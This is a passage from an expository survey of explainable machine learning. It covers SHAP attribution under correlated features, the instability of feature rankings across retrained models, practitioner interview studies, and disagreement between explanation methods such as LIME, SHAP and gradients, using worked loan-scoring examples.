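For example, take a model that multiplies two independent features, A and B, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Its average output is 0. When A and B are both 1, the output is 1, so each feature gets a score of 0.5. Now add C, an exact copy of B, and use the version of SHAP that accounts for correlations when filling in unknown features. A's score rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each, so their combined score is 1/3, down from the 0.5 that B had alone. If B is a protected attribute and C a stand-in for it, two fairness audits of what is effectively the same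 model can reach different figures depending on whether they count C.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) looked at what happens when a developer trains the model again. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, they consider rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP scores, and define three requirements:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
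- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with coverage or with the sum-to-output property.

They proved that no ranking can meet all three if the models have the Rashomon property. This property holds when, for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

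The proof takes four lines. Suppose one loan model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking has to put one of these two features above the other. If it puts income first, a stable ranking must do so for both models, which makes it unfaithful to the second. If it puts the ratio first, it is unfaithful to the first model.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The central theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but how often real models have this property is still unknown. Some of their other results rest on a simplified account of boosted trees, models that add up many small decision trees. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, this account predicts that the model will use the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as the other. In their experiments, the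 ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

Strong correlation between features makes the Rashomon property likely but doesn't guarantee it. The features must also be similarly important. In loan data from the company Lending Club, borrowers' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the models, and retraining never reversed the order. Training must also vary between runs. When Caraker and colleagues turned off the random sampling of rows and columns in XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, 50 training runs gave identical rankings.

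They also trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features switched order in more than 10% of the models. Reversals were therefore common on benchmark data, but the pair could be anywhere in the ranking, so the most important feature didn't necessarily change in all 52 datasets. *Signal or noise?* found a similar problem in networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points all performed well, yet their heatmaps had an average correlation of only 0.52.

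### What averaging gains and gives up

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, for example 25, and averaging each feature's importance over all of them. If two features are equally useful, random differences in which one each model relies on tend to cancel out. The analyst then reports a tie when the remaining gap is small compared with the variation between models. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduced reversals from 18.7% to 3.7%.

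A stable ranking of very similar features requires averaging their scores over more models. In a breast-cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and the order of their scores reversed 48% of the time between single models. With averages of 25 models, the order still reversed about 30% of the time, and it took averages of 50 to eliminate the reversals.

Averaging the scores across training runs makes them stable but not complete, and the average no longer describes any one model. Suppose the loan model in use relies almost entirely on income, while models from other training runs rely on the debt ratio, so the two features tie on average. A researcher who wants to know which features predict default should report the tie, because the preference for income was an accident of training. An engineer investigating why this model refuses so many people needs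 its own scores, which show its reliance on income.

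## Interviews and surveys on who uses explanations and for what

For their 2020 study, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations to find out what people in organisations want from explanations. About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. The other thirty or so came from some twenty companies, universities and non-profits, and described how organisations had used explanations.

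The data scientists without explanation tools hoped such tools would help them find out why a model does badly on certain inputs, notice when incoming data no longer resemble the training data, give customers reasons for decisions, and get models through internal audits. Organisations that already used explanations used them mainly for debugging. The usual readers were machine-learning engineers checking a model before its release, and explanations seldom reached the people affected by the model's decisions. Feature scores, usually Shapley values, were the most common type of explanation, and nobody reported deploying a global explanation.

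One company helped financial institutions explain their credit-risk models. Before a model went live, risk analysts checked its Shapley values to make sure it relied on the features a person would use. Customer-support staff could also turn the scores into percentages, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". In this format, the refused applicant from the loan example would be told that income made up 62.5% of the decision, debt 37.5% and years in the job 0%, but not that two more years in the job would be enough for approval. The company did not yet show explanations directly to customers, but hoped to do so.

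Practical problems also kept explanations away from the public. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation took too long and tended to pick out a few very unusual drivers who influenced everyone's premium. Other organisations struggled to find counterfactuals that a person could act on, and three were concerned that explanations might reveal private data or details of the model.

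Most of the organisations that had deployed explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for the industry. They had probably thought about explanations more than most organisations, which makes it more striking that they explained so little to outsiders.

### How organisations judged their explanations

Bhatt and colleagues listed eight deployments along with the criterion each organisation used to compare explanations. Six of them used feature scores:

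| Model's purpose | Who read the scores | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan repayment | Loan officers | Sum-to-output property |
| Assessing insurance risk | Risk analysts | Sum-to-output property |
| Finding malicious reviews | Content moderators | Sum-to-output property |
| Distributing cash | Engineers | Stability under small changes to the input |
| Detecting smiles | Engineers | Faithfulness |
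| Classifying the sentiment of posts | Quality-assurance engineers | Size of a change to the input |

These organisations used the same type of explanation but disagreed on what makes one good. Their differences don't prove that each criterion suited its readers. All three deployments for people outside engineering used the sum-to-output property as a criterion, and exact SHAP scores have that property by definition. Checking for it can expose a poor approximation, but none of the six criteria measures whether a loan officer understands the scores or makes better decisions with them.

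Besides their formal criteria, organisations usually treated the judgement of domain experts as the implicit standard of correctness. Some had experts vet explanations before anyone else saw them. The company that worked on credit risk preferred Shapley values to LIME partly because LIME's explanations didn't fit human intuition.

Comparing explanations with expert opinion can be a good way to find faults in a model. Another company analysed videos of drivers' faces, and its engineers expected a heatmap for a smile to highlight the mouth. But the heatmap for a separate model that detected raised cheeks also highlighted the mouth. This showed the engineers that the model had learned a shortcut, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile.

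The same comparison is a poor way to choose an explanation method. A method that highlighted the mouth in every video would look right for the smile detector, even if the model relied on something else. An organisation that keeps methods whose explanations its experts agree with will tend to favour those that make its models look sensible.

### One decision, several questions

Bhatt and colleagues mostly divided people by position, such as executive, engineer or end user. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, looked more closely at how these people deal with one another. They interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies and described three roles. Model builders develop a model and connect it to the company's data. Model breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, look for faults in it. Model consumers use its output and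 often work for the same company as the builders. One person can have several roles.

Much of what the interviewees called interpretability was communication between these people. Builders and domain experts discussed which features made sense before a model existed. In banks, builders also wrote documents with auditors to justify each feature. Later, builders used explanations to persuade colleagues that a model was worth adopting. One interviewee said, "people respond to use cases and anecdotes way better than they respond to math". An explanation may persuade a colleague without being accurate, so the colleague's approval is weak evidence of its quality.

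People have different questions about a refused loan depending on their role. According to the head of AI at a bank that lends to businesses, its representatives must be able to justify a refusal to the customer. But they also want to grant more loans, so they look for explanations that suggest how to get a refused loan approved. An auditor of the same model wants to know whether it complies with the law. A list of the most important features might give the customer a sufficient reason for the refusal without showing the representative what to change.

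People who want a ranking of features don't always care most about the top ones. One consultant found that the most important features were usually obvious, and that the fifth or sixth was more likely to be something new that the business could influence. A data scientist in healthcare found that doctors had five things they always looked at, and had little use for a list of the model's ten most important features if they couldn't act on those features.

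Sometimes people cared less about a model's predictions than about what they could learn from it. A data scientist at a social-media company built a model to predict which users would return, mainly to learn what was associated with returning. An explanation used this way has to be informative about users, not only about the model. An explanation that is faithful to the model could still mislead the company about its users, just as a high score for age could mislead a doctor in the blood-pressure example.

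### Separating what people know from what they want

A role such as "model consumer" combines two things: what a person knows and what they want to do. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, proposed describing these separately. They distinguish three types of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from study, instrumental knowledge from learning to use tools, and personal knowledge from experience and culture. Each can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider setting in which people meet the model, which Suresh and colleagues call the milieu. For lending, the nine combinations might look like this:

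| Knowledge about | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training | Using a modelling toolkit | Tricks learned on earlier projects |
| Lending | Credit law | Operating a bank's scoring system | Having been refused a loan |
| The milieu | The history of discrimination in lending | Familiarity with other automated systems | The values of one's community |

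The second half of the framework describes needs at three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it, which are too broad to achieve directly. Below these are seven objectives:

- to debug or improve the model;
- to make sure that it complies with rules;
- to decide how to act on its output;
- to justify an action based on the output;
- to find out how one's data are being used;
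- to learn about the subject;
- to contest a decision.

The lowest level consists of tasks, such as judging whether a prediction is reliable or detecting discrimination. One task can serve several objectives. For instance, someone contesting a decision and an official deciding whether to rely on the model may both look for discrimination but need it presented differently.

Job titles are poor predictors of what people need from an explanation because they don't determine people's knowledge or objectives. Doctors and patients are both consumers of a diagnostic model, but they differ in medical knowledge. They also use the model for different decisions, since doctors decide what to prescribe and patients decide whether to accept it. People with different jobs can also share an objective. For example, a lawyer or an activist may want to contest a decision as much as the person it affects. People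 who live with a model's mistakes may also notice faults that its developers have missed.

Refused loan applicants can differ in both what they know and what they need an explanation for. One might be a statistician who can read the loan formula, and another might never have heard of a weighted sum. Both might first ask what to change, which calls for a counterfactual they can understand. If they then suspect that the lender treated them unfairly, they need to know how it treats similar applicants, and the counterfactual no longer helps.

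Suresh and colleagues derived the framework from earlier literature and used it to classify 58 papers on interpretability systems or their users. In the row for machine learning, they placed 23 papers under instrumental knowledge, 15 under formal knowledge and only 2 under personal knowledge. Such a classification can reveal which users researchers have neglected, but it doesn't show that people get better explanations when designers use the framework. The framework also doesn't prescribe a method for each combination of knowledge and objective. In evaluation, it has the more modest use of helping researchers describe whom they tested. If they report only that they tested an explanation on "end users", readers lack most of what they need to judge whether the result applies to anyone else.

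### Explaining models to people outside the technical team

Later interviews suggest that organisations still find it easier to explain models to engineers than to anyone else. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German. The most common challenge, named by ten practitioners, was communicating with non-technical people. Seven complained of a lack of standard approaches.

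The practitioners used SHAP and LIME mainly for technical and legal audiences. Habiba and colleagues found that seven participants wanted to explain things to end users, among others, but five of them had no standard way of doing it. One safety expert doubted that describing a model's inner workings would help end users, and suggested telling them about its robustness and performance in terms they could understand. That might be more useful than any feature score for someone who only wants to know how far to rely on a system.

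Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 practitioners and academic researchers working on language applications, such as detecting hate speech or matching CVs to jobs, and found similar difficulties. All 15 used methods that alter the input and observe the effect on the output; eight had used SHAP and seven LIME. When asked what makes an explanation useful, they mentioned that it should reflect what the model does and be easy to understand.

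An explanation that made sense to these experts could still be unclear to their clients. The experts could also have trouble with explanations outside their own field. For example, a language engineer working with a model that classified medical texts understood the explanation method but could not tell from that whether the highlighted words made medical sense. The interviewees therefore wanted explanations adapted to what each group of users knows and needs, much as Suresh and colleagues had proposed. They based this view on experience of failed communication rather than on comparisons of adapted and standard explanations.

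These studies mostly asked people who build models what other people need. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, put the question to possible recipients. They surveyed 32 clinical practitioners, 78% of whom were nurses, about a model that used admission notes to predict whether an intensive-care patient would die in hospital. Each participant saw an example of four kinds of explanation:

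- LIME highlights, which marked words for and against the predicted outcome;
- attention highlights, based on weights inside the prediction model;
- records of similar patients;
- written reasons for and against the prediction.

Fifteen participants ranked the written reasons first, twelve chose LIME, and none chose the attention highlights. Twenty-one participants complained that the highlighted words had little to do with the outcome. Some of these words were uninformative, such as "of" and "with".

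The popularity of the written reasons is a reason to be cautious about surveys of this kind, because the prediction model didn't produce them. Hou and Wang gave the patient's note and the prediction to a separate language model, GPT-4, and asked it for reasons for and against the prediction. Its answers could therefore be medically sound and easy to read but unrelated to why the first model made its prediction. The attention weights did come from the prediction model, although researchers dispute whether such weights explain a model's output. The participants couldn't tell which explanations were faithful to the model. Hou and Wang had also checked the examples beforehand to make sure they contained nothing obviously wrong or irrelevant, so the survey couldn't show how clinicians would react to a bad explanation.

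The participants all worked in healthcare and looked at the same model, but their comments showed differences that a preference ranking alone would have hidden. Several said their preferences depended on how much time they had. One said that the highlights save time "and we need that", but thought written reasons would offer more depth in calmer conditions. Others saw the written reasons as a way to communicate with patients' families. The records of similar patients ranked last as a tool for real clinical work, yet more participants said that these records increased trust than said the same about either kind of highlighting.

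### Explanations that people find helpful but don't know how to check

The most recent of these surveys appears in *Position*, a 2026 paper subtitled *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used explanations. The main results cover 34 people who had used post hoc methods. About 71% of them worked in academia and 18% in industry. For most questions they could choose several answers:

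| Question | Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did you choose this method? | Easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% | 18 |
| | Popular | 47.1% | 16 |
| | Backed by rigorous research | 29.4% | 10 |
| How did you check correctness? | Comparison with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
| | Sanity checks | 38.2% | 13 |
| | A quantitative measure | 35.3% | 12 |
| | A user study | 11.8% | 4 |
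| What difficulties did you have? | Not knowing how to check quality | 44.1% | 15 |
| | Understanding the results or explaining them to end users | 44.1% | 15 |
| How much did the method help? | Significantly | 44.1% | 15 |
| | Moderately | 32.4% | 11 |

Respondents still most often checked explanations by comparing them with expert knowledge, six years after Bhatt and colleagues described experts' judgement as the implicit standard. Another eight people either assumed that the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, or hadn't checked and weren't sure. The intended audience was broader than in the earlier interviews: 62% meant their explanations for machine-learning specialists, 50% for experts in other subjects and 29% for non-experts. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed mostly academics, whereas Bhatt and colleagues asked what organisations actually deployed, so the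 difference isn't evidence of a trend.

Of the 34 people, 26 (76.5%) found explanations at least moderately helpful and 15 did not know how to check their quality, so at least seven gave both answers. Both could be true, because an explanation of unknown quality can still provide a useful lead. For example, a developer who sees from a LIME explanation that a classifier relies on the word "Posting" can confirm the problem by looking at the training data. But when the purpose is to increase trust, which 59% of respondents gave as a goal, a wrong explanation that nobody checks may seem just as helpful as a right one.

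Dhaini and colleagues got a much more negative answer in their interviews, where 11 of the 15 participants said that the explanation methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. The two results are compatible, because a method can help with a project and still fall short of what its users wanted. But the difference shows how much a satisfaction figure depends on the wording of the question.

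Neither figure is a good estimate for practitioners in general. Even if the 34 respondents had been a random sample, the share of people who don't know how to check quality could plausibly be between about 30% and 60%. The numbers of respondents who gave ease and popularity as reasons for choosing a method differ by only two. The sample was also not random, and Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts, and 14 agreed to take part. Hong and colleagues and Habiba and colleagues recruited largely through acquaintances and referrals.

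Even with more respondents, these studies could not reliably show whether explanations improve people's decisions, because people don't know what they would have decided without them. People can report what they were trying to do, whom they wanted to inform and where they got stuck, and the studies agree on much of this despite their different samples. But respondents may also misread an explanation and never find out. Moshkovitz and colleagues mention this risk themselves, citing work by Kaur and colleagues in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused.

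### How often researchers test explanations with people

Moshkovitz and colleagues also examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences, covering 2023 and 2024. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the claims in each paper. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% claimed to include a user study. The same share claimed to formally define explainability or interpretability.

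The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). Those answers covered 20 questions, so they provide almost no evidence about the accuracy of the user-study count. If the language model was wrong in 12% of cases, the true share of papers with user studies could be well above or below 11%. But errors at that rate could not eliminate the difference between the shares of papers with user studies and with faithfulness tests. A paper that claims to have tested faithfulness may also have used only a deletion score.

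The share of user studies is low partly because of where the papers appeared. The same procedure gave shares of 19% and 20% at a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference in 2025. The count left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, reported a far lower figure. They searched a large database of publications and preprints and found 18,254 papers with terms related to explainable AI in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". The researchers read these 253 papers, set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation method with people.

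This figure is almost certainly too low. The search looked for words like "human" or "user" shortly before words like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not before "study". It therefore missed tests that an abstract described only as a "user study", and it also missed tests described only in the main text. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to 7%, fairly close to the 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues reported for a narrower set of papers. An earlier review of 300 conference papers, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five had evaluated explanations with users. The share depends on the search and the conferences, but in all these counts only a minority of papers test explanations with people.

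Among the papers that Suh and colleagues read in full, 237 were on topic and contained phrases suggesting human involvement, but 109 of these included no test of their explanations with people. Some only used data from people to train a model or compared the model's explanations with human annotations. Others described their method as explainable by design and a test as unnecessary.

When there was a test, it was often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't say how many people took part, and several relied on two or three domain experts. Many recruited students, even for tools meant for doctors or pilots. Participants often only had to say whether they found an explanation "explainable", or choose between it and an obviously worse one. Both surveys of the literature count such a test as human evaluation, but it records an opinion, as the clinicians' ranking did. A fluent explanation unrelated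 to the model could pass it.

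## Watching data scientists read explanations and choose between them

Interviews miss misreadings that people don't know they have made. Researchers can catch these by planting known faults in a dataset and watching whether people with explanation tools notice them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) did this with data scientists at a large technology company.

They began by interviewing six data scientists about what goes wrong when they build and check models. From the answers they drew up a list of six common problems and built them into a task based on Adult Income, a public dataset from the 1994 US census. The models they trained on it predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists then examined a model and answered questions about it:

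| Problem | How the researchers built it in | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled-in missing values | Set age to 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
| One category under several names | Used "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" | 1 of 11 |
| Two features with the same information | Included education as both a category and a number | 3 of 11 |
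| Arbitrary categories | Sorted weekly working hours into four ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Asked how to improve the model based on 20 of its errors | 8 of 11 |

Each participant got a notebook with the data, a model and an explanation tool, along with a printed tutorial. Five of them used SHAP to explain a model made of boosted trees. The other six worked with a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature:

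score = f₁(age) + f₂(working hours) + f₃(education) + …

The loan formula is a GAM in which every curve is a straight line. A GAM's curves can take any shape that fits the data, for example rising until age 50 and then falling. Age affects the score only through its own curve, so a plot of that curve shows age's full effect on the score. The two models were about equally accurate (90.7% for the GAM and 90.4% for the trees).

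Participants found about 2.5 of the six problems on average. Yet they rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

Even the figure of 2.5 overstates how well participants did, because most of the successes came from the outdated data and the shortage of cases, which are not problems one spots in a plot. For the other four problems, the researchers asked directly about the affected feature and counted any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more tests as noticing. Participants still noticed these problems only 11 times out of a possible 44.

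### The spike at age 38

Data scientists often replace missing values with the average. The researchers had done this with age, but only for high earners, so an age of 38, the average, became a sign of high income. The models learned this, and their predictions jumped at 38. One participant with a GAM saw the jump in the plot and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

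Another participant, who had SHAP, went further and compared averages in the data. The participant concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" and rated their confidence 7 out of 7. But the test used the same altered data as the model, so its agreement with SHAP was not evidence that the ages were right.

The explanation was faithful, because the model did give higher scores to people aged 38. With a GAM, faithfulness isn't in question. In the survey reported in *Position*, respondents who used only interpretable models never mentioned a quantitative measure when asked how they checked correctness, presumably because they had no separate explanation to compare with the model. But someone deciding whether to use the income model needs to know whether the spike reflects how earnings vary with age. Seeing the plot can raise that question, but answering it requires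 knowing how the data were produced.

Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One said that SHAP, as a publicly available tool, "must be doing something right". Another admitted that they didn't fully understand what SHAP values were, but assumed the tool showed them for a reason. Two others made little use of their tools. One objected that the GAM plots were only a visualisation and came with no interpretation, and the other gave up on SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its values.

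The participants were eleven volunteers from one company, working in a single session on a dataset that most of them barely knew. In their own jobs, they might have known that someone had filled in the missing ages, or could have asked. But nobody at work would have pointed them to the age feature and asked about it. The study therefore doesn't show how many problems data scientists miss in practice, but it does show that people can feel they understand an explanation and still overlook what is wrong with the model. If the researchers had only interviewed the participants afterwards, they would mostly have heard them say that they understood the explanations.

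### Plots with the wrong feature names

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, recruited through company mailing lists and social media. They showed each person plots from either the GAM or SHAP. For about half the participants, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important, and vice versa.

| Outcome | Effect of rearranging the names | GAM compared with SHAP |
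|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at reading the plots | No difference found | Higher |
| Confidence in own understanding | No difference found | Higher |
| Mental effort | No difference found | Lower |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No difference found | No difference found |
| Confidence that the model was reasonable | Lower | Lower, if the names were rearranged |
| Rating of the model's readiness for deployment | No difference found | No difference found |

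The rearranged names made people less confident in the model, so they weren't ignoring the content of the plots. But their ratings of whether the model was ready for deployment didn't fall as well. Only 18% of all participants gave it a low rating and 14% a neutral one. With about a hundred people on each side of the comparison, a small difference could have gone undetected, but a large drop would probably have shown up.

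One participant looked at rearranged SHAP plots and decided that a high income made "actual sense" for a married, white, college-educated person with a full-time job. People can plausibly link almost anything recorded in a census to income, so the rearranged plots may not have looked very strange. Nonsensical explanations might be easier to recognise in a field where fewer features seem relevant.

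Participants could often read a plot without knowing what it measured. The accuracy questions, such as which feature was third most important, only required comparing the lengths of bars. When the researchers asked what the scores in the explanation of a single prediction represented, 5.6% of participants described them accurately, and 54.6% showed no understanding at all. Only 1.9% accurately described the scores in the overall ranking of features.

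That ranking doesn't show how a feature's effect varies from person to person. *Summarize with Caution* (2022) calls it "makeshift", because tools such as the SHAP package produce it by averaging the absolute sizes of local scores. Suppose one feature changes the output by 1 for a tenth of the people and by 0 for everyone else, while another changes it by 0.1 for everyone. Both average 0.1, so an auditor who wants to know whether the model treats a minority differently would have to look at the individual scores.

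The GAM's advantage over SHAP is useful to know when choosing between these two packages. But the packages explained different models and drew different plots, so we can't tell from the survey which of these differences helped.

### Ready-made plots and the people without them

Neither part of the 2020 study included people without an explanation tool. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added a group without one. They gave 119 practitioners the same income data, including the false ages, and five multiple-choice questions about the data and model. Two groups had static plots, and two had interactive dashboards that let them edit a person's details and see the new prediction.

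| What participants had | Correct answers | Minutes spent on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59% | 19.7 | 4.2 |
| GAM plots | 44% | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| SHAP plots | 42% | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Dashboard with a GAM | 41% | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Dashboard with SHAP | 42% | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The groups with tools did very badly. Each question had five options, two of which counted as correct, so random guessing would have scored 40%. These participants often chose a wrong answer that the plots made look obvious, so they were not simply guessing. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues attribute these choices to satisficing, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough.

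These results don't show that people do better without explanations, because the group without ready-made plots could write code to produce their own, with help from optional hints. For one question, the hint contained the plot that the other groups saw from the start. The main difference was that these participants had to work for their explanations, and they spent four to six times as long on the questions. Everyone received the same $25 gift card regardless of their answers, so those with ready-made plots had little reason to take longer. The experiment can't separate the effect of the plots from that of the extra time.

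The two studies also differ on confidence. In the 2020 survey, people who were more confident in their understanding read the plots more accurately (a correlation of 0.49), but in the 2024 experiment, those more confident in their answers were less accurate (−0.25). This may be because survey participants had to say what a plot showed, while participants in the experiment had to draw conclusions about the data and the model. The experiment's correlation also combines all five groups, so it may be negative largely because the group without ready-made plots was both more accurate and less confident.

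### What counts as disagreement

Participants in these studies each had one explanation tool, but many data scientists use several. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies who regularly used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the explanations disagreed.

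Almost all of them said the scores were not comparable, because LIME and SHAP calculate different things. They looked instead at whether the explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. As an example, suppose that two methods explain why a lender refused an applicant, and that negative scores count against the applicant:

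| Feature | Method A | Rank in A | Method B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 2 |
| Debt | −0.3 | 2 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Years in job | +0.2 | 3 | −0.3 | 3 |
| Age | +0.1 | 4 | +0.1 | 4 |

The ranks depend on the size of a score and ignore its sign. Four of the measures look only at the top k features. With k = 3, they come out as follows:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top features that the two lists have in common. Both lists contain income, debt and years in job, so it is 3/3 = 1.
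- Sign agreement is the share that are in both lists and have the same sign. Income and debt qualify, so it is 2/3.
- Rank agreement is the share that are in the same position in both lists. Only years in job qualifies, so it is 1/3.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign. No feature qualifies, so it is 0.

The other two measures compare the order of any features the user chooses, here all four:

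- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order. Only income and debt switch places, so it is 5/6.
- Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Here it is 0.8.

Agreement between the same two explanations therefore ranges from 0 to 1, depending on the measure. The methods agree perfectly for a bank employee who only has to name the three main factors, but an applicant who wants to know whether changing jobs recently was a mistake gets opposite answers.

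### How much the methods disagree, and why

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. Besides LIME and Kernel SHAP, they used Integrated Gradients and three other methods based on the model's slope. Gradient is the slope itself, SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input, and Gradient × Input multiplies the slope for each feature by that feature's value.

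The methods often disagreed, but how much depended on the data and on which methods were compared. For a neural network trained on the data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes gave negatively correlated rankings of the features. For the news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored large regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

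Some of these figures need a baseline. The defendant data had seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Any two such lists share at least three features, so feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and two random rankings would average 0.71. With long texts, two methods are much less likely to give a word exactly the same rank by chance. A lower score for text than for a small table is therefore partly a result of the measure.

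On the data about defendants, the slope-based methods formed two pairs. Gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but there was strong disagreement between the pairs. The loan formula shows how this can happen without any method making a mistake. For the refused applicant, who has an income of 0, a debt of 2 and 1 year in the job, three of the methods give these scores:

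| Feature | Gradient | Gradient × Input | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Debt | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Years in job | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Gradient shows what one more unit of each feature would do to the score. Gradient × Input shows how the features add up to the applicant's total of −0.4, and SHAP shows why that total is below average. Gradient and SHAP both rank income as the most important feature, but with opposite signs, while Gradient × Input gives it no importance. An applicant who wants to improve the score should look at the first column.

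*Local Additive Feature Attribution* advises analysts to make three checks before treating a disagreement between explanations as a real conflict. First, they should check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. Second, they should check that both use the same baseline and treat unknown features in the same way. Third, they should rule out approximation error by comparing each explanation with a more exact calculation.

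*GRANITE* (2026) tries to reduce disagreement that comes from correlated features or from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. It divides the data into regions where these effects are small. In the earlier example, the model multiplies two features, A and B, each either 1 or −1. Whenever A is 1, the output is B, so that region has no interaction for the methods to treat differently. The drawback is that the reader gets several explanations of the model instead of one.

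Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, instead train the model with a penalty for disagreement between two explanation methods, Gradient and Integrated Gradients. On housing data from California, this also raised the pairwise rank agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME from 56% to 79%, although neither was part of the penalty. The models became somewhat less accurate; on one dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. More agreement makes the choice of method matter less, although Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable.

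Using one method doesn't guarantee consistent explanations either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares SHAP scores across different types of model and finds that the scores can differ even when the models make the same predictions. Which model's scores to use depends on the question, as it does with retrained models.

### How practitioners choose between explanations

To find out what people do when explanations disagree, Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with another 25 participants, about half of them from universities. Each saw five pairs of explanations for predictions that a defendant was at high risk of reoffending. In 68% of cases, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. If they saw any disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on, or answer "it depends".

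They chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in only 7%. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method was better in general, for example because it had a stronger theory or was more recent (33%).
- One explanation was a better match for their intuition (32%).
- LIME and SHAP were the right methods for data in tables (23%).

Someone could give the first or third reason without looking at the explanations. The second is risky, as the age-38 spike shows. But one participant used intuition more critically, treating the high importance of age and race as a possible sign of biased data.

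None of the three reasons concerns what the explanation was for, but participants couldn't have chosen on that basis because the study didn't give them a purpose. A defence lawyer contesting the prediction and an engineer debugging the model might have chosen different explanations from the same pair.

The researchers also asked participants about their own work, where fourteen had encountered disagreements between explanations. Seven of these used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five had no way of resolving the disagreements, and two suggested using a measure such as faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no solution, but that is only 12 of 14 people, so the figure is better evidence that such habits exist than of how common they are.

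*XALIGN* (2026) argues for using disagreements between explanations to learn about the model instead of trying to choose one explanation. That fits the loan example, where the reader learns more from the three sets of scores together than from any one of them. But the reader has to know what each method calculates, and in the 2020 survey very few people could say what even one set of scores meant.

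### Would better training or displays solve the problem?

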